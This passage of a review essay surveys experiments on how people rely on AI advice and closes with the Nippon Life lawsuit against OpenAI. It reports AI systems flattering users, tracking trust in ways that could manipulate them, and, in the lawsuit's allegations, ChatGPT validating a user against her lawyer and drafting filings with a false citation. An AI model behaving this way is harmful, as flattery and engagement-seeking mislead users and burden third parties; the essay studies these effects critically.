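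Trust in the system explained 5.8% of the variance in the weight of advice (a correlation of about 0.24). The dermatologists apparently filled in the trust questionnaire after seeing the images, so this link may partly reflect people rating the system according to how much they had just used it. But most of them hardly moved towards the AI at all, which left little variation in behaviour for trust to explain.

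Participants who trusted the AI more were more likely to switch to its answer when they were wrong and it was right, but also less likely to keep their own answer when they were right and it was wrong. The paper states that trust explained 24.1% of the variance in the first outcome and 21% in the second, but its test statistics imply about 6% and 4%. The reported figures appear to be correlations (0.241 and 0.21) presented as percentages of variance.

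Trust can both help and harm because it applies to the system as a whole. A dermatologist who trusts an AI gives more weight to all its recommendations, including the wrong ones. If dermatologists could adjust their trust to the AI's accuracy on each image, trust would help only with the good advice, but people seldom have the information to make that adjustment.

Whether more trust improves accuracy then depends on how often the AI is right when the two disagree. In the study, each extra point of trust on a 5-point scale went with about 5 percentage points more correct switching and 7 points less correct resistance. Suppose that these estimates reflect an effect of trust, and let *q* be the share of disagreements in which the AI is right. An extra point of trust then breaks even when:

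5*q* = 7(1 − *q*), so *q* = 7/12, or about 58%

Among cases where either the AI or the person was right at first, but not both, the AI was right in 71%. In 100 such cases, an extra point of trust would have gained about 3.5 correct answers and lost 2. If the AI had been right in only half of them, the same extra trust would have lowered accuracy. Because the estimates are rounded, the break-even point, where extra trust neither raises nor lowers accuracy, is uncertain by a few percentage points. The calculation also counts all errors equally, although a missed melanoma can do more harm than a false alarm.

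These dermatologists erred far more often by rejecting the AI's correct answers than by accepting its wrong ones. They switched to the AI's answer in only 10% of the cases where it was right and they had been wrong, and kept their own answer in 86% of the cases where they had been right and the AI was wrong. Their accuracy rose by about one percentage point.

### General attitudes and stated preferences

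Answers to broader questions about AI seem to predict even less. In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?*, Kornowicz and Thommes (2024) asked 216 people in the UK to predict whether patients had heart disease and whether football teams had won their home matches. An AI adviser used six of the 12 facts that participants could see, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. About half of the participants could choose whether an expert, an algorithm or both had selected those six facts. They chose both 48% of the time, an expert alone 32% and an algorithm alone 20%.

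Participants' behaviour didn't reflect these preferences. The other participants could not choose the selection method. They read that an expert, an algorithm or both had selected the facts, but the advice was the same in every condition. Across 2,669 disagreements, participants switched to the AI's answer 45% of the time, and neither the selection method nor the freedom to choose it made a significant difference. Positive and negative attitudes to AI in general didn't significantly predict switching either. Participants' confidence in their first answer did predict it, and someone 10 points more confident, on a scale from 0 to 100, was about 5 percentage points less likely to switch.

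Participants' behaviour didn't match their stated preferences, but the experiment didn't test trust directly. Someone can prefer that an expert choose the facts without expecting better advice, and participants could see the facts and judge for themselves whether they were sensible. Expert selection may also have had a moderate effect, since the estimated odds of switching were 1.27 times as high with it as with selection by an algorithm (95% confidence interval about 0.86 to 1.87). Kornowicz and Thommes cite a more direct comparison by Rabinovitch and colleagues, whose participants said they preferred a human adviser to an algorithm but used the advice of both equally.

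### Trust just before each decision

General attitudes also don't reflect what people learn from using a particular system. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested whether people's trust in an AI, which they rated from 0 to 10 after every question, predicted what they did on the next one. Some participants were lay people answering school science questions, and others were doctors diagnosing patients from written descriptions. Each went through the standard advice procedure 30 times and learned after every question who had been right.

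In this design, people rate their trust before making the decision it is supposed to predict, so the decision can't influence the rating. The rating can also change as people watch the AI succeed or fail. Srinivasan and Thomason note that earlier studies found no link between reliance and people's general propensity to trust. That is unsurprising, because a fixed trait can't explain why the same person follows the AI on one question and rejects it on the next.

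A general tendency to trust may still affect reliance indirectly. Dermatologists with a stronger tendency to trust also had more trust in the particular system, which was in turn associated with more reliance on it. But an indirect link gets weaker at each step. If the general tendency has a correlation of 0.4 with trust in the system, and trust in the system has a correlation of 0.24 with reliance, the overall correlation is only about 0.1. A study would need nearly 800 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

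When participants first disagreed with the AI, the share who switched to its answer rose steeply with their trust. The correlations were between 0.80 and 0.95, far higher than among dermatologists, mostly because Srinivasan and Thomason correlated trust levels with the average switching rate at each level. Averaging raises the correlation by removing nearly all the variation between individual decisions.

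Suppose the chance of switching rises steadily from 30% at a trust level of 0 to 70% at a level of 10, and every level is equally common. The correlation between trust level and the average switching rate at each level is then 1. Across individual decisions, the correlation is about 0.25, and trust explains about 6% of the variance. The same behaviour can therefore produce a near-perfect correlation in a study that averages decisions by trust level and a weak one in a study that analyses them individually.

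A link of this size still matters. When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. A doctor may have high trust because the AI has just been right several times, and following it more often would then be reasonable. Srinivasan and Thomason instead describe very high and very low trust as biases that cloud judgement, though they acknowledge that high trust is less of a problem when the AI is much more accurate than the user.

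Srinivasan and Thomason also pooled all decisions at each trust level, which mixes lasting differences in trust between people with the rises and falls in each person's trust during the session. The correlations therefore can't show how much a change in one person's trust changes that person's behaviour.

### Explanations that depend on the user's trust

If users' level of trust makes them too quick to accept or reject an AI's advice, the AI could present its advice differently depending on that level. Srinivasan and Thomason tested this in five further experiments.

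In the first, the AI added a short argument for its answer whenever the user's trust was below 5. Under-reliance at those moments fell by 13% to 31%, and the share of correct final decisions rose by 10% to 19%. Over-reliance did not rise as much as under-reliance fell, even though the AI argued for its answer whether or not it was right, perhaps because sceptical users read the arguments critically. Showing an argument every time worked less well and made doctors' decisions less accurate.

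In the second experiment, when a user's trust was above 8, the AI gave its answer along with a reason it might be wrong. For example, it diagnosed laryngitis but added that pain around one tonsil might suggest a different infection. Over-reliance at those moments fell by 10% to 23%, and accuracy rose by 8% to 20%. In the third experiment, the AI used both kinds of explanation, each at the appropriate level of trust, and users made more accurate decisions than with either kind alone.

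The fourth experiment changed only the timing. Making trusting users wait 10 seconds before their final decision reduced over-reliance. Showing distrustful users a 10-second message that the AI was thinking didn't help, which suggests that they needed reasons more than a pause.

These experiments used simulated AI advice. In the fifth, however, 60 lay people answered science questions with help from a real but small language model, Llama 3.1 8B. The table covers cases where the user's trust was low or high and their first answer differed from the model's.

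| Trust before the decision | Measure | Same presentation for everyone | Explanations adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Under-reliance | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Above 8 | Over-reliance | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Below 5 or above 8 | Correct final decisions | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The results are promising but come from small groups, with 20 doctors or 30 lay people in each condition. Even fewer people had moments of very high or low trust. When Srinivasan and Thomason calculated reliance separately for each person, most conditions had fewer than 10 people with enough of these moments to include.

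It would also be hard to use the method outside an experiment. Participants reported their trust after every question and immediately learned the correct answer, whereas a doctor may wait weeks to find out whether a diagnosis was right. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from what had happened earlier in the session, such as how often the AI had recently been right. Their estimates had correlations of between 0.25 and 0.51 with reported trust, and were poor at identifying when an intervention was needed. They also warn that a system able to track trust could manipulate its users, and recommend telling users about the tracking.

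### Trust, checking and a friendly manner

Trust may affect whether people check an AI's answer. In an experiment by Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), *The Decision to Verify*, 199 people answered six factual questions with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. The chatbot was right on three. One question asked which animals, apart from primates, were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The chatbot answered Asian elephants, but the correct answer was bottlenose dolphins. Participants could search the web or consult other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

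Most of the 199 participants were consistent about checking, with 82 visiting ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to look elsewhere and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. Yazan and colleagues call this "prior" trust, but they asked about it after the six questions, so using the chatbot may have influenced the trust participants reported.

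For each standard deviation of extra trust, participants' odds of answering correctly were about 70% higher when the chatbot was right and about 30% lower when it was wrong. Their odds of agreeing with one of its wrong answers doubled. Shaw and Nave found a similar pattern in their puzzles, but the increase was larger. Because this chatbot was wrong half the time, the effects cancelled out, and trust had no detectable effect on overall accuracy. The more trusting participants would presumably have done better with a chatbot that was usually right.

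Failing to check may not have caused the extra mistakes, because visiting ordinary websites didn't predict accuracy. This may be because Yazan and colleagues picked topics on which online sources conflict, and took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results. A participant who looked up the mirror question could easily find a page that also named elephants.

Agreement depended even more on how hard participants thought a question was for the chatbot. An increase of one standard deviation in perceived difficulty cut the odds of agreeing by more than 80%, while the same increase in general trust raised them by about two thirds. This suggests that people's judgement about a specific question predicts reliance better than their general attitude does. But participants rated the difficulty after answering, and some may have rated a question as harder to justify their decision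 to reject the chatbot's answer.

The chatbot's manner may also affect reliance. Half of the participants used a version that added emojis and remarks such as "Amazing question!" to the same answers. Their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice those of the other participants, although both groups checked other sources about equally often. This difference in agreement was only modestly significant (p = .030), and the friendly version did not significantly affect accuracy or agreement across all questions.

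*The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* (Mizrak, Kirgiz and Demirel, 2026) gives firmer evidence from a larger experiment. In it, 462 working adults were asked six times which of two countries had the larger population, and an AI always recommended the country they had not picked. For half of the participants, the AI first acknowledged their point of view and called their choice understandable. This raised the odds of switching by about 50% when participants had been right and by 80% when they had been wrong. If 40% would have switched after a neutral message, these increases would raise the share to about 50% and 55%, respectively. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant.

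Mizrak and colleagues assigned the two messages at random, so the considerate one must have caused the extra switching. It is less certain whether it did so by increasing trust, because it was longer as well as warmer, and participants rated the AI's authority and reliability only after making all six decisions. Still, people gave more weight to advice because of a manner that was no evidence of its accuracy.

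### Trust in the expert

Following an AI that contradicts an expert also means rejecting the expert's judgment, which for a professional is often their own. The more experienced dermatologists trusted the AI less and were less likely to switch to its correct answers, but were better at resisting its wrong ones. Their gain in accuracy from its advice didn't differ significantly from that of their junior colleagues.

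A patient's trust in a doctor can change during a disagreement between the doctor and an AI. In the Penn State experiment that Tutella describes, a chatbot played a human doctor, "Dr. Alex", and an AI gave a second opinion. Dr. Alex seemed more credible when the AI agreed, and lazier and less certain when it disagreed.

These effects appeared only among participants who found Dr. Alex human-like. Perceived uncertainty increased especially strongly among people who believed that machines are more accurate and objective than humans. When an AI and a doctor disagree, trust in AI may therefore lead people both to give the AI's advice more weight and to think less of the doctor.

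Suppose a patient rates their trust in a doctor at 8 out of 10 and in an AI at 6, and the AI then contradicts the doctor. If the disagreement lowers their trust in the doctor to 5, they may follow the AI even though they trust it no more than before. A researcher who measured only trust in the AI would find no change that explains the decision.

It is unknown whether patients change sides in this way. Tutella reports how participants saw the doctor and the recommendation, but not whose advice they would have followed. S. Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers, suggests that doctors explain why an AI might disagree, for instance because its data come mostly from white Western patients and this patient is neither white nor Western. That might protect the doctor's credibility, but it would help the patient only if the explanation were true. A doctor who explains away a correct warning keeps the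 patient's trust but leaves them with the wrong treatment.

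## Does following AI advice harm other people? Evidence from experiments

People can follow wrong AI advice without harming anyone else. For example, a doctor may follow a poor recommendation that makes no difference to the patient. To show that reliance on AI harms third parties, an experiment has to establish four things:

1. The advice was wrong.
2. It changed the user's decision.
3. The changed decision hurt someone other than the user.
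4. The user would have made better decisions without the advice.

The last condition covers all the user's decisions, including those where the AI was right. Suppose following an AI's advice causes a doctor to make 5 new errors per 100 patients but prevents 15 others. Those 5 patients have a real grievance, but the doctor would treat 10 more patients wrongly by ignoring the AI. The comparison also depends on what the user would have done without the AI. If they would have asked an expert, the AI's advice should be compared with the expert's.

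The partner in the investment game could lose real money, but experimenters can't let strangers suffer serious harm from bad advice, so the victims in the experiments below are imaginary.

### Military decisions about life and death

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, simulated drone strikes to see whether people would follow an unreliable robot when lives seemed to be at stake. Each participant flew 12 missions, which worked as follows:

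1. Eight aerial photographs flashed by for 650 milliseconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians.
2. One photograph reappeared without its symbol. The participant said whether it had shown enemies or civilians, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.
3. A robot gave its own opinion.
4. The participant answered again, then decided whether to fire a missile.

The robot said it could process such images but could make mistakes, and stressed that the decisions were the participant's. In fact, it disagreed with participants in half the missions, whether or not they were right. Participants first saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction a drone strike causes. They also learned that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so they could not avoid harm by never firing. Participants did not find out during the missions whether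 their decisions were correct.

The first experiment had 135 participants, recruited from a university, and the second had 423 Americans who took part online.

| | University sample | Online sample |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final answer correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Kept their answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |

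Accuracy fell by 18 and 24 percentage points in missions where the robot disagreed and hardly changed in the others. The loss over all missions was about 9 and 12 points, so participants would have done better without the robot.

They did not follow it blindly. The averages for the university sample imply that, when the robot disagreed, participants gave up 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their wrong ones. But most of their first answers were correct, so they lost more by switching than they gained. (The same calculation for the online sample gives 70% and 62%, although Holbrook and colleagues report that people there were also less likely to give up correct answers. The published averages may not cover exactly the same missions.)

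Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have recognised the robot as faulty, since it admitted to being fallible and disagreed so often. But frequent disagreement was poor evidence of a fault. Someone who is right 72% of the time would disagree with an equally accurate robot in about 5 missions out of 12, and someone guessing would disagree with a perfect robot in 6. By the outcome standard, participants clearly over-relied on the robot. It is less clear that they should have known better, though they had no evidence that the robot was more accurate than they were.

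Online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. In both experiments, people who considered the robot more intelligent were more likely to change their answers when it disagreed. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that participants changed their minds at least partly because they trusted the robot's competence. But participants gave these ratings after the missions, so some may have rated the robot highly because they had followed it. People were also more likely to switch when they were less sure of their own answer. In the university sample, initial confidence averaged 49 among those who switched and 66 among those who didn't.

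Participants were less willing to change their minds after identifying civilians than after identifying enemies. Wrong advice to hold fire therefore swayed them more than wrong advice to fire, which would give bystanders some protection in a real strike. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task doesn't model how armed forces identify targets.

There was also no human adviser, so a person who disagreed at random might have changed as many minds. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) compared human and robot assistants. In that study, 62 US military cadets worked on command exercises for three months, 21 with a human assistant and 41 with a humanoid robot.

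The cadets then considered an imaginary war with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers (about 6 million deaths) to sacrificing all the civilians (about 4 million). They first chose alone. Their assistant then recommended minimising total deaths, and they chose again. Finally, the same assistant recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, and they chose a third time.

After the first recommendation, 10 of the 21 cadets with a human assistant and 20 of the 41 with a robot changed their choice. Of these 30, 28 changed it again after the second recommendation, and 16 returned to their original choice. Statements about simply following the assistant never made up more than 8% of the written explanations. Cadets wrote about the number of lives saved, the innocence of civilians and the risks that soldiers accept, and some said they did not trust a computer's morals.

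The cadets' explanations are weak evidence that they weren't deferring. Anyone who changes their mind after receiving advice can find a reason for the new choice, and here the recommendation supplied one. Almost everyone who changed their choice after the first recommendation changed it again when the same adviser recommended the opposite. Some were probably returning to their own view, because the second recommendation was closer to what most cadets had first chosen. Tossell and colleagues had no group that reconsidered without advice, so it's unclear how many would have changed their minds anyway.

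The study can't show that the advice did harm, because the dilemma has no agreed correct answer. Following the first recommendation saves up to 2 million lives in total but kills civilians instead of soldiers. The comparison between the human and robot advisers is also imprecise. The share of participants who changed their choice differed by about 1 percentage point, with a margin of error of roughly 26 points.

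### Experts who could have caught the error

Participants in the drone missions had little chance of discovering that the robot was unreliable. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026, *PLOS Digital Health*), participants saw the result of every decision immediately. The 223 participants came from an online survey platform and said they were physicians. Every participant decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 imaginary patients with a made-up disease.

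An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the drug worked equally well in both groups in the first experiment and not at all in the second. The doctors later judged the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct judgment was the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

| | Effective drug (105 doctors) | Useless drug (118 doctors) |
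|---|---|---|
| Recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| Treated, if "highly sensitive" | 89% | 78% |
| Treated, if "less sensitive" | 56% | 37% |
| Judged effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Judged effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct judgment for both groups | 50 | 0 |

When the drug was effective, the wrong labels put some patients at a disadvantage. Based on the treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would have recovered, compared with 48% of the "less sensitive" ones, or about 5 fewer recoveries in a group of 30. When the drug was useless, the labels harmed no one, because the simulated drug had no side effects and did not replace a better treatment.

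The experiment can't establish whether patients as a whole would have done better without the AI, because no doctors worked without the labels. If doctors without labels would have treated 89% of all patients, the labels prevented about 5 recoveries out of 60 patients. If they would have treated 72%, roughly the average of the two rates, the labels only shifted recoveries from one group to the other.

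Vinas and colleagues conclude that doctors struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted the AI. This conclusion is partly unfair to the doctors who had the effective drug. Each saw results for an average of about 27 treated "highly sensitive" patients and 17 treated "less sensitive" ones. With so few patients, equal recovery rates can't rule out a true difference of 25 percentage points. A doctor who assumed that someone had tested the AI could reasonably still place some trust in its labels.

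Misjudging the useless drug is harder to excuse, because untreated patients recovered as often as treated ones, and the average doctor saw about 25 untreated patients. In both experiments, the average judgment for the "highly sensitive" group was close to 70, which was the recovery rate among treated patients. Many doctors may have ignored what happened to the untreated patients.

The error may not depend on the use of AI. In *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources*, an earlier study by the same team, members of the public made similar mistakes with a classification that the researchers had not explicitly described as an AI's. In the experiment with the effective drug, neither how reliable doctors considered the AI nor their general attitude to AI predicted whom they treated.

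Experts can also receive poor advice without making worse decisions overall. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested 228 American critical care physicians on cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They chose complex cases from real patients, and the AI's advice on these was often poor.

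For each case, physicians chose among 14 to 16 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Five specialists had rated every option in advance, and a choice counted as optimal if it had the highest rating. The AI presented its advice in one of three ways.

| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
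| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No form of advice made a significant difference compared with no advice. Physicians who received a single recommendation did far better than they would have by always following it. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that they would have chosen better without the AI, although it can't rule out a small effect in either direction.

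Many physicians adapted the advice, for example by accepting the recommended amount of fluid but changing the blood pressure drug. When a single recommendation was poor, 39% chose a treatment one step away from it, compared with 26% of unaided physicians, but the difference was not statistically significant. Treatments one step away were much more likely to be optimal than those further from the recommendation.

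The advice still misled some physicians. The share who chose exactly the recommended treatment rose from 8% to 27%, and Sivaraman and colleagues found that this rise did not differ significantly between good and poor recommendations. When the AI wrongly warned against a good treatment, only 4% chose it, compared with 16% of unaided physicians. In a hospital, these decisions could hurt individual patients even if patients did no worse on average.

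Only seven of the 158 physicians who left comments wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the case, or something similar. One said, "I felt like someone else was watching over me". The treatments physicians chose are therefore better evidence of careful reasoning than their comments.

The physicians probably resisted poor advice better than the drone participants because they could assess each case from their own knowledge and accept part of a recommendation. The drone participants had to rely on a fading memory and choose between two answers.

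*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers in which expertise was less protective. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a checklist showing which of the five answers were correct, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10, said to come from either an AI or a human colleague. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, for which the fair grade was 8, and others saw one with a single correct answer, for which it was 2. The teachers then gave their own grade.

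| Proposed grade | Average distance from the fair grade, "colleague" | Average distance from the fair grade, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Only the difference for harsh grades was statistically significant. Goulas and colleagues estimate it at 22% after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, while the raw averages differ by about 14%. A real student would lose marks because a teacher believed an AI had set the grade.

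But most of the error was there even when the proposed grade came from a colleague. The AI label added 0.2 to 0.3 points to a gap of nearly 1.4. Teachers always saw a proposed grade, so the experiment can't show how much of the remaining gap came from following advice and how much from their own marking habits.

Teachers deferred more to the AI's harsh grades than to a colleague's, even though they thought less of the AI. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that teachers rated the AI as less fair, competent and accountable than a colleague, and that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant". Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to perceived ability, arguing that teachers saw a grader labelled as an AI as more competent than one labelled as a colleague. This is puzzling because they also report that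 teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's, even when the grade was harsh, which would be a reason to correct its grades more.

### Deference to AI or to any second opinion

Experiments that vary the stated source of advice can separate deference to AI from deference to advisers in general. Moral advice is a useful test because many people doubt that a machine has any moral authority. In *Zombies in the Loop?* (2021; journal version 2022), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked participants to resolve an ethical dilemma with advice from an algorithm. Participants followed the advice even when they knew nothing about the algorithm's training data or had learned something that should have made them distrust the algorithm.

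In *AI-Powered Moral Advisors*, a summary of a talk, Krügel describes online studies in which an adviser declared the less ethical option in a decision acceptable or unacceptable. The decisions concerned recruitment, organ donation and criminal prosecution, where a bad choice would hurt someone else. Participants followed AI advisers about as much as human ones. The researchers conclude that people trust AI too much, though not necessarily more than they trust a human.

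*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) later found the same for a chatbot. In the experiment, 1,269 people judged whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway tram from killing five people. They first read advice from ChatGPT for or against pushing, with or without reasons. Half of the conditions attributed this advice to an unnamed "moral advisor" instead.

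| Stated source | Approved of pushing when advised to push | Approved of pushing when advised not to |
|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser, with reasons | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, without reasons | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without reasons | 77% | 23% |

The advice had a very large effect, but neither its source nor the reasons made a significant difference. If anything, the moral adviser had more influence, since changing its advice moved approval by 57 to 59 points, compared with 43 to 54 for ChatGPT. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing a painful dilemma welcome any advice that relieves them of the choice and find reasons for it afterwards. Participants who followed the advice rated it more plausible when it came from ChatGPT, although the wording was the same. This supports the doubts about the cadets' explanations of their own choices.

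The table shows which experiments compared AI with a human adviser and which measured decisions made without advice. It includes the investment game that Klingbeil and colleagues used.

| Experiment | Human adviser | Decisions without advice |
|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | none | participants' first answers |
| Tossell and colleagues | long-term teammate | participants' first answers |
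| Vinas and colleagues | none | none |
| Sivaraman and colleagues | none | one case per physician |
| Goulas and colleagues | fellow teacher | none |
| Krügel and colleagues (ChatGPT) | "moral advisor" | none |
| Klingbeil and colleagues | expert | control group |

Only two of these experiments included a human with relevant professional expertise (the fellow teacher and the expert in the investment game), and even in those, each participant saw advice from only one source. None of the seven shows what happens to third parties when someone sides with an AI against an expert who disagrees. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, people compared AI and expert advice directly, and 57% preferred GPT-4's advice to that of the *New York Times* ethics columnist. But they were judging advice given to someone else, and their preference had no consequences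 for anyone.

The experiments that compared AI with human advisers suggest that much of the harm comes from deference to advice in general. Teachers deferred somewhat more to AI, but only when its grade was harsh, and the moral advice studies found no extra deference to AI. Replacing a bad AI with an equally bad human adviser might therefore do little to protect third parties. An AI can still do more total harm, because it can give the same bad advice to far more people.

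### When someone else bears the loss or the blame

People may also check advice less carefully when someone else will bear the loss from a mistake. An experiment could test this by giving everyone the same wrong advice and making the user bear the loss in half of the cases and a stranger in the other half. None of the experiments above did this. The drone participants, doctors and teachers had no money at stake in the accuracy of their answers, and their mistakes harmed no real person. These experiments therefore can't distinguish participants who didn't care about other people from those who didn't care about the survey. Payment and feedback made Shaw and Nave's participants reject more wrong answers, so some of the errors by the drone participants, doctors and teachers may be due to lack of effort.

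People sometimes have a reason to leave an error uncorrected. *Algorithms as partners in crime* (2023) reports that people who could have corrected a machine's bad decisions took advantage of them instead. Such a person may know that the machine is wrong. This failing differs from underestimating the chance of an error or accidentally leaving the third party's loss out of the cost threshold.

People also seem to follow advice selectively when it gives them permission to behave badly. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), participants followed AI-generated advice that encouraged dishonesty but not advice that encouraged honesty. If they had simply been deferring to AI, they should have followed both. Their behaviour was indistinguishable from that of people given human-written advice, and telling them the source did not reduce the influence of the dishonest advice.

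The same study offers some evidence on whether users follow AI because they can blame it. Participants held AI and human advisers responsible to a similar degree, so AI was not an especially good excuse, though either kind of adviser might have served as one. A direct test would vary whether users have to answer for the result, which none of these experiments did. In Holbrook and colleagues' study, the robot told participants that the final decision was theirs, and most still changed their answers when it disagreed. There was no comparison group without this reminder, so its effect is unknown.

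These explanations call for different remedies. Accurate information about the robot could have helped the drone participants, who believed the robot was better at the task than they were. It would do little to stop someone who already knows the advice is wrong but follows it because another person will bear the consequences.

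## Legal and medical cases in which users preferred an AI's advice to a professional's

On 4 March 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) sued OpenAI in Chicago, claiming that ChatGPT had helped a woman break a settlement after her own lawyer told her the case was closed. Nippon puts its costs at about $300,000. The experiments did not cover this kind of situation, in which someone sides with an AI against an expert and a third party says it bore the cost.

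### From a closed case to dozens of filings

Graciela Dela Torre had disability insurance through her employer. The insurer, Nippon, paid her benefits for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow from 2019 until November 2021. She sued a year after the payments stopped, and the two sides settled.

| Date | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January 2024 | Dela Torre settles and gives up all claims over the policy | the court later held the agreement valid |
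| 24 January 2024 | The court dismisses her lawsuit "with prejudice", meaning for good | court order |
| 3 January 2025 | She tells her lawyer she wants to challenge the settlement | alleged |
| 7 January 2025 | The lawyer replies that the case can't be reopened | alleged |
| Soon afterwards | She asks ChatGPT whether the reply is gaslighting, is told that it is, and dismisses her lawyers | alleged |
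| 22 January 2025 | She files a motion to reopen the case | court record, but ChatGPT's authorship is alleged |
| 12 February 2025 | She sues two other companies | court record |
| 13 February 2025 | The court refuses to reopen the first case | court order |
| 10 March 2025 | She adds Nippon to the second lawsuit | court record |

Nippon makes its allegations about ChatGPT "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for things a party doesn't know first-hand. The complaint paraphrases rather than quotes the exchange about gaslighting. By its account, ChatGPT replied that the lawyer's letter invalidated Dela Torre's feelings, dismissed her perspective and deflected responsibility.

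The court's ruling that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit" supports the lawyer. The lawyer had slightly overstated the point, because Rule 60(b) of the federal court rules lets a judge reopen a case on a few narrow grounds. Dela Torre's motion relied on two of them, new evidence and misconduct. But that second ground applies to an opposing party's misconduct, and the motion accused her own former lawyer of pressuring her to sign a blank signature page.

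There is fairly good evidence that ChatGPT drafted at least some of the filings. One cites a decision called *Carr v. Gateway*, but the law reports contain other cases at that citation. When Nippon's side asked ChatGPT about the decision, it gave the same false reference. The filings also share ChatGPT's layout, including a "scales of justice" icon beside some headings.

According to the complaint, Dela Torre followed her motion to reopen with 21 more motions, a subpoena and eight notices. In the second lawsuit she filed 44 motions and similar papers and 14 requests for "judicial notice", which ask a court to accept a fact without proof. Allowing for one document counted in both of those groups, the total is nearly 90. Nippon gave the total as over sixty in a later brief, according to *When the Chatbot Reopens a Closed File*, an analysis by Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that represents insurers.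 At $300,000 in total, each document cost Nippon roughly $3,400 to $5,000.

Some of these filings came before the court's refusal. On 3 February, for example, Dela Torre demanded Nippon's surveillance records within five days, and on 7 February she tried to bring one of its executives into the closed case.

The dispute also affected Nippon's in-house lawyer. Dela Torre accused the lawyer of forgery and demanded proof of injuries that the lawyer had suffered in an accident. The complaint against OpenAI lists the lawyer among Nippon's attorneys, which is a reason to read its account of Dela Torre's conduct with some care.

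No court has decided whether ChatGPT caused any of this. The lawyer Eran Kahana writes in Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* that courts found that the filings served no legitimate purpose, but this is Nippon's description of them in its complaint. The outcome of the second lawsuit is also unclear. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* reported in March 2026 that Nippon had successfully defended both lawsuits, but in its complaint, filed the same month, Nippon calls the second one "the present lawsuit".

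### The three claims and OpenAI's answer

Nippon's first claim is interference with a contract. Under Illinois law, Nippon has to show that there was a valid contract, that OpenAI knew about it, that OpenAI intentionally and without justification induced Dela Torre to break it, that she did so as a result, and that Nippon suffered a loss. Nippon argues that OpenAI knew because Dela Torre described the settlement to ChatGPT. To show intent, it alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep users engaged, and that ChatGPT therefore gave Dela Torre the help she wanted.

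The second claim is abuse of process, which means using legal procedures for a purpose they weren't designed to serve. It requires an ulterior motive and an improper act. Nippon alleges that Dela Torre wanted revenge and that OpenAI aided her by drafting the papers. This claim doesn't depend on whether software can practise law.

Nippon's third claim relies on an Illinois law that bars anyone without a licence from practising law. The state's courts have long counted giving legal advice and drafting legal papers as practising law. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, Kalish (2026) argues that a friend who had done for Dela Torre what ChatGPT allegedly did would clearly have broken this law. Kalish also points out that Illinois has a separate 1917 law against corporations providing legal services. That law looks like the better fit, but Nippon didn't rely on it.

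Besides its costs, Nippon wants $10 million in punitive damages and a court order to stop OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

OpenAI asked the court in May 2026 to dismiss the case. It argued that ChatGPT isn't a person and has no legal knowledge or skill, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. On this argument, a system that predicts words can't intend to induce a breach or knowingly assist an abuse. Houston Harbaugh lists several narrower defences:

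- Illinois doesn't allow interference claims based on what someone did in an earlier lawsuit.
- A legal privilege protects conduct connected with court filings.
- Challenging a release is not the same as breaching it.
- Abuse of process requires the misuse of something like an arrest or a seizure, not just too many motions.
- Only licensed lawyers can sue over unlicensed practice, and Nippon isn't one.

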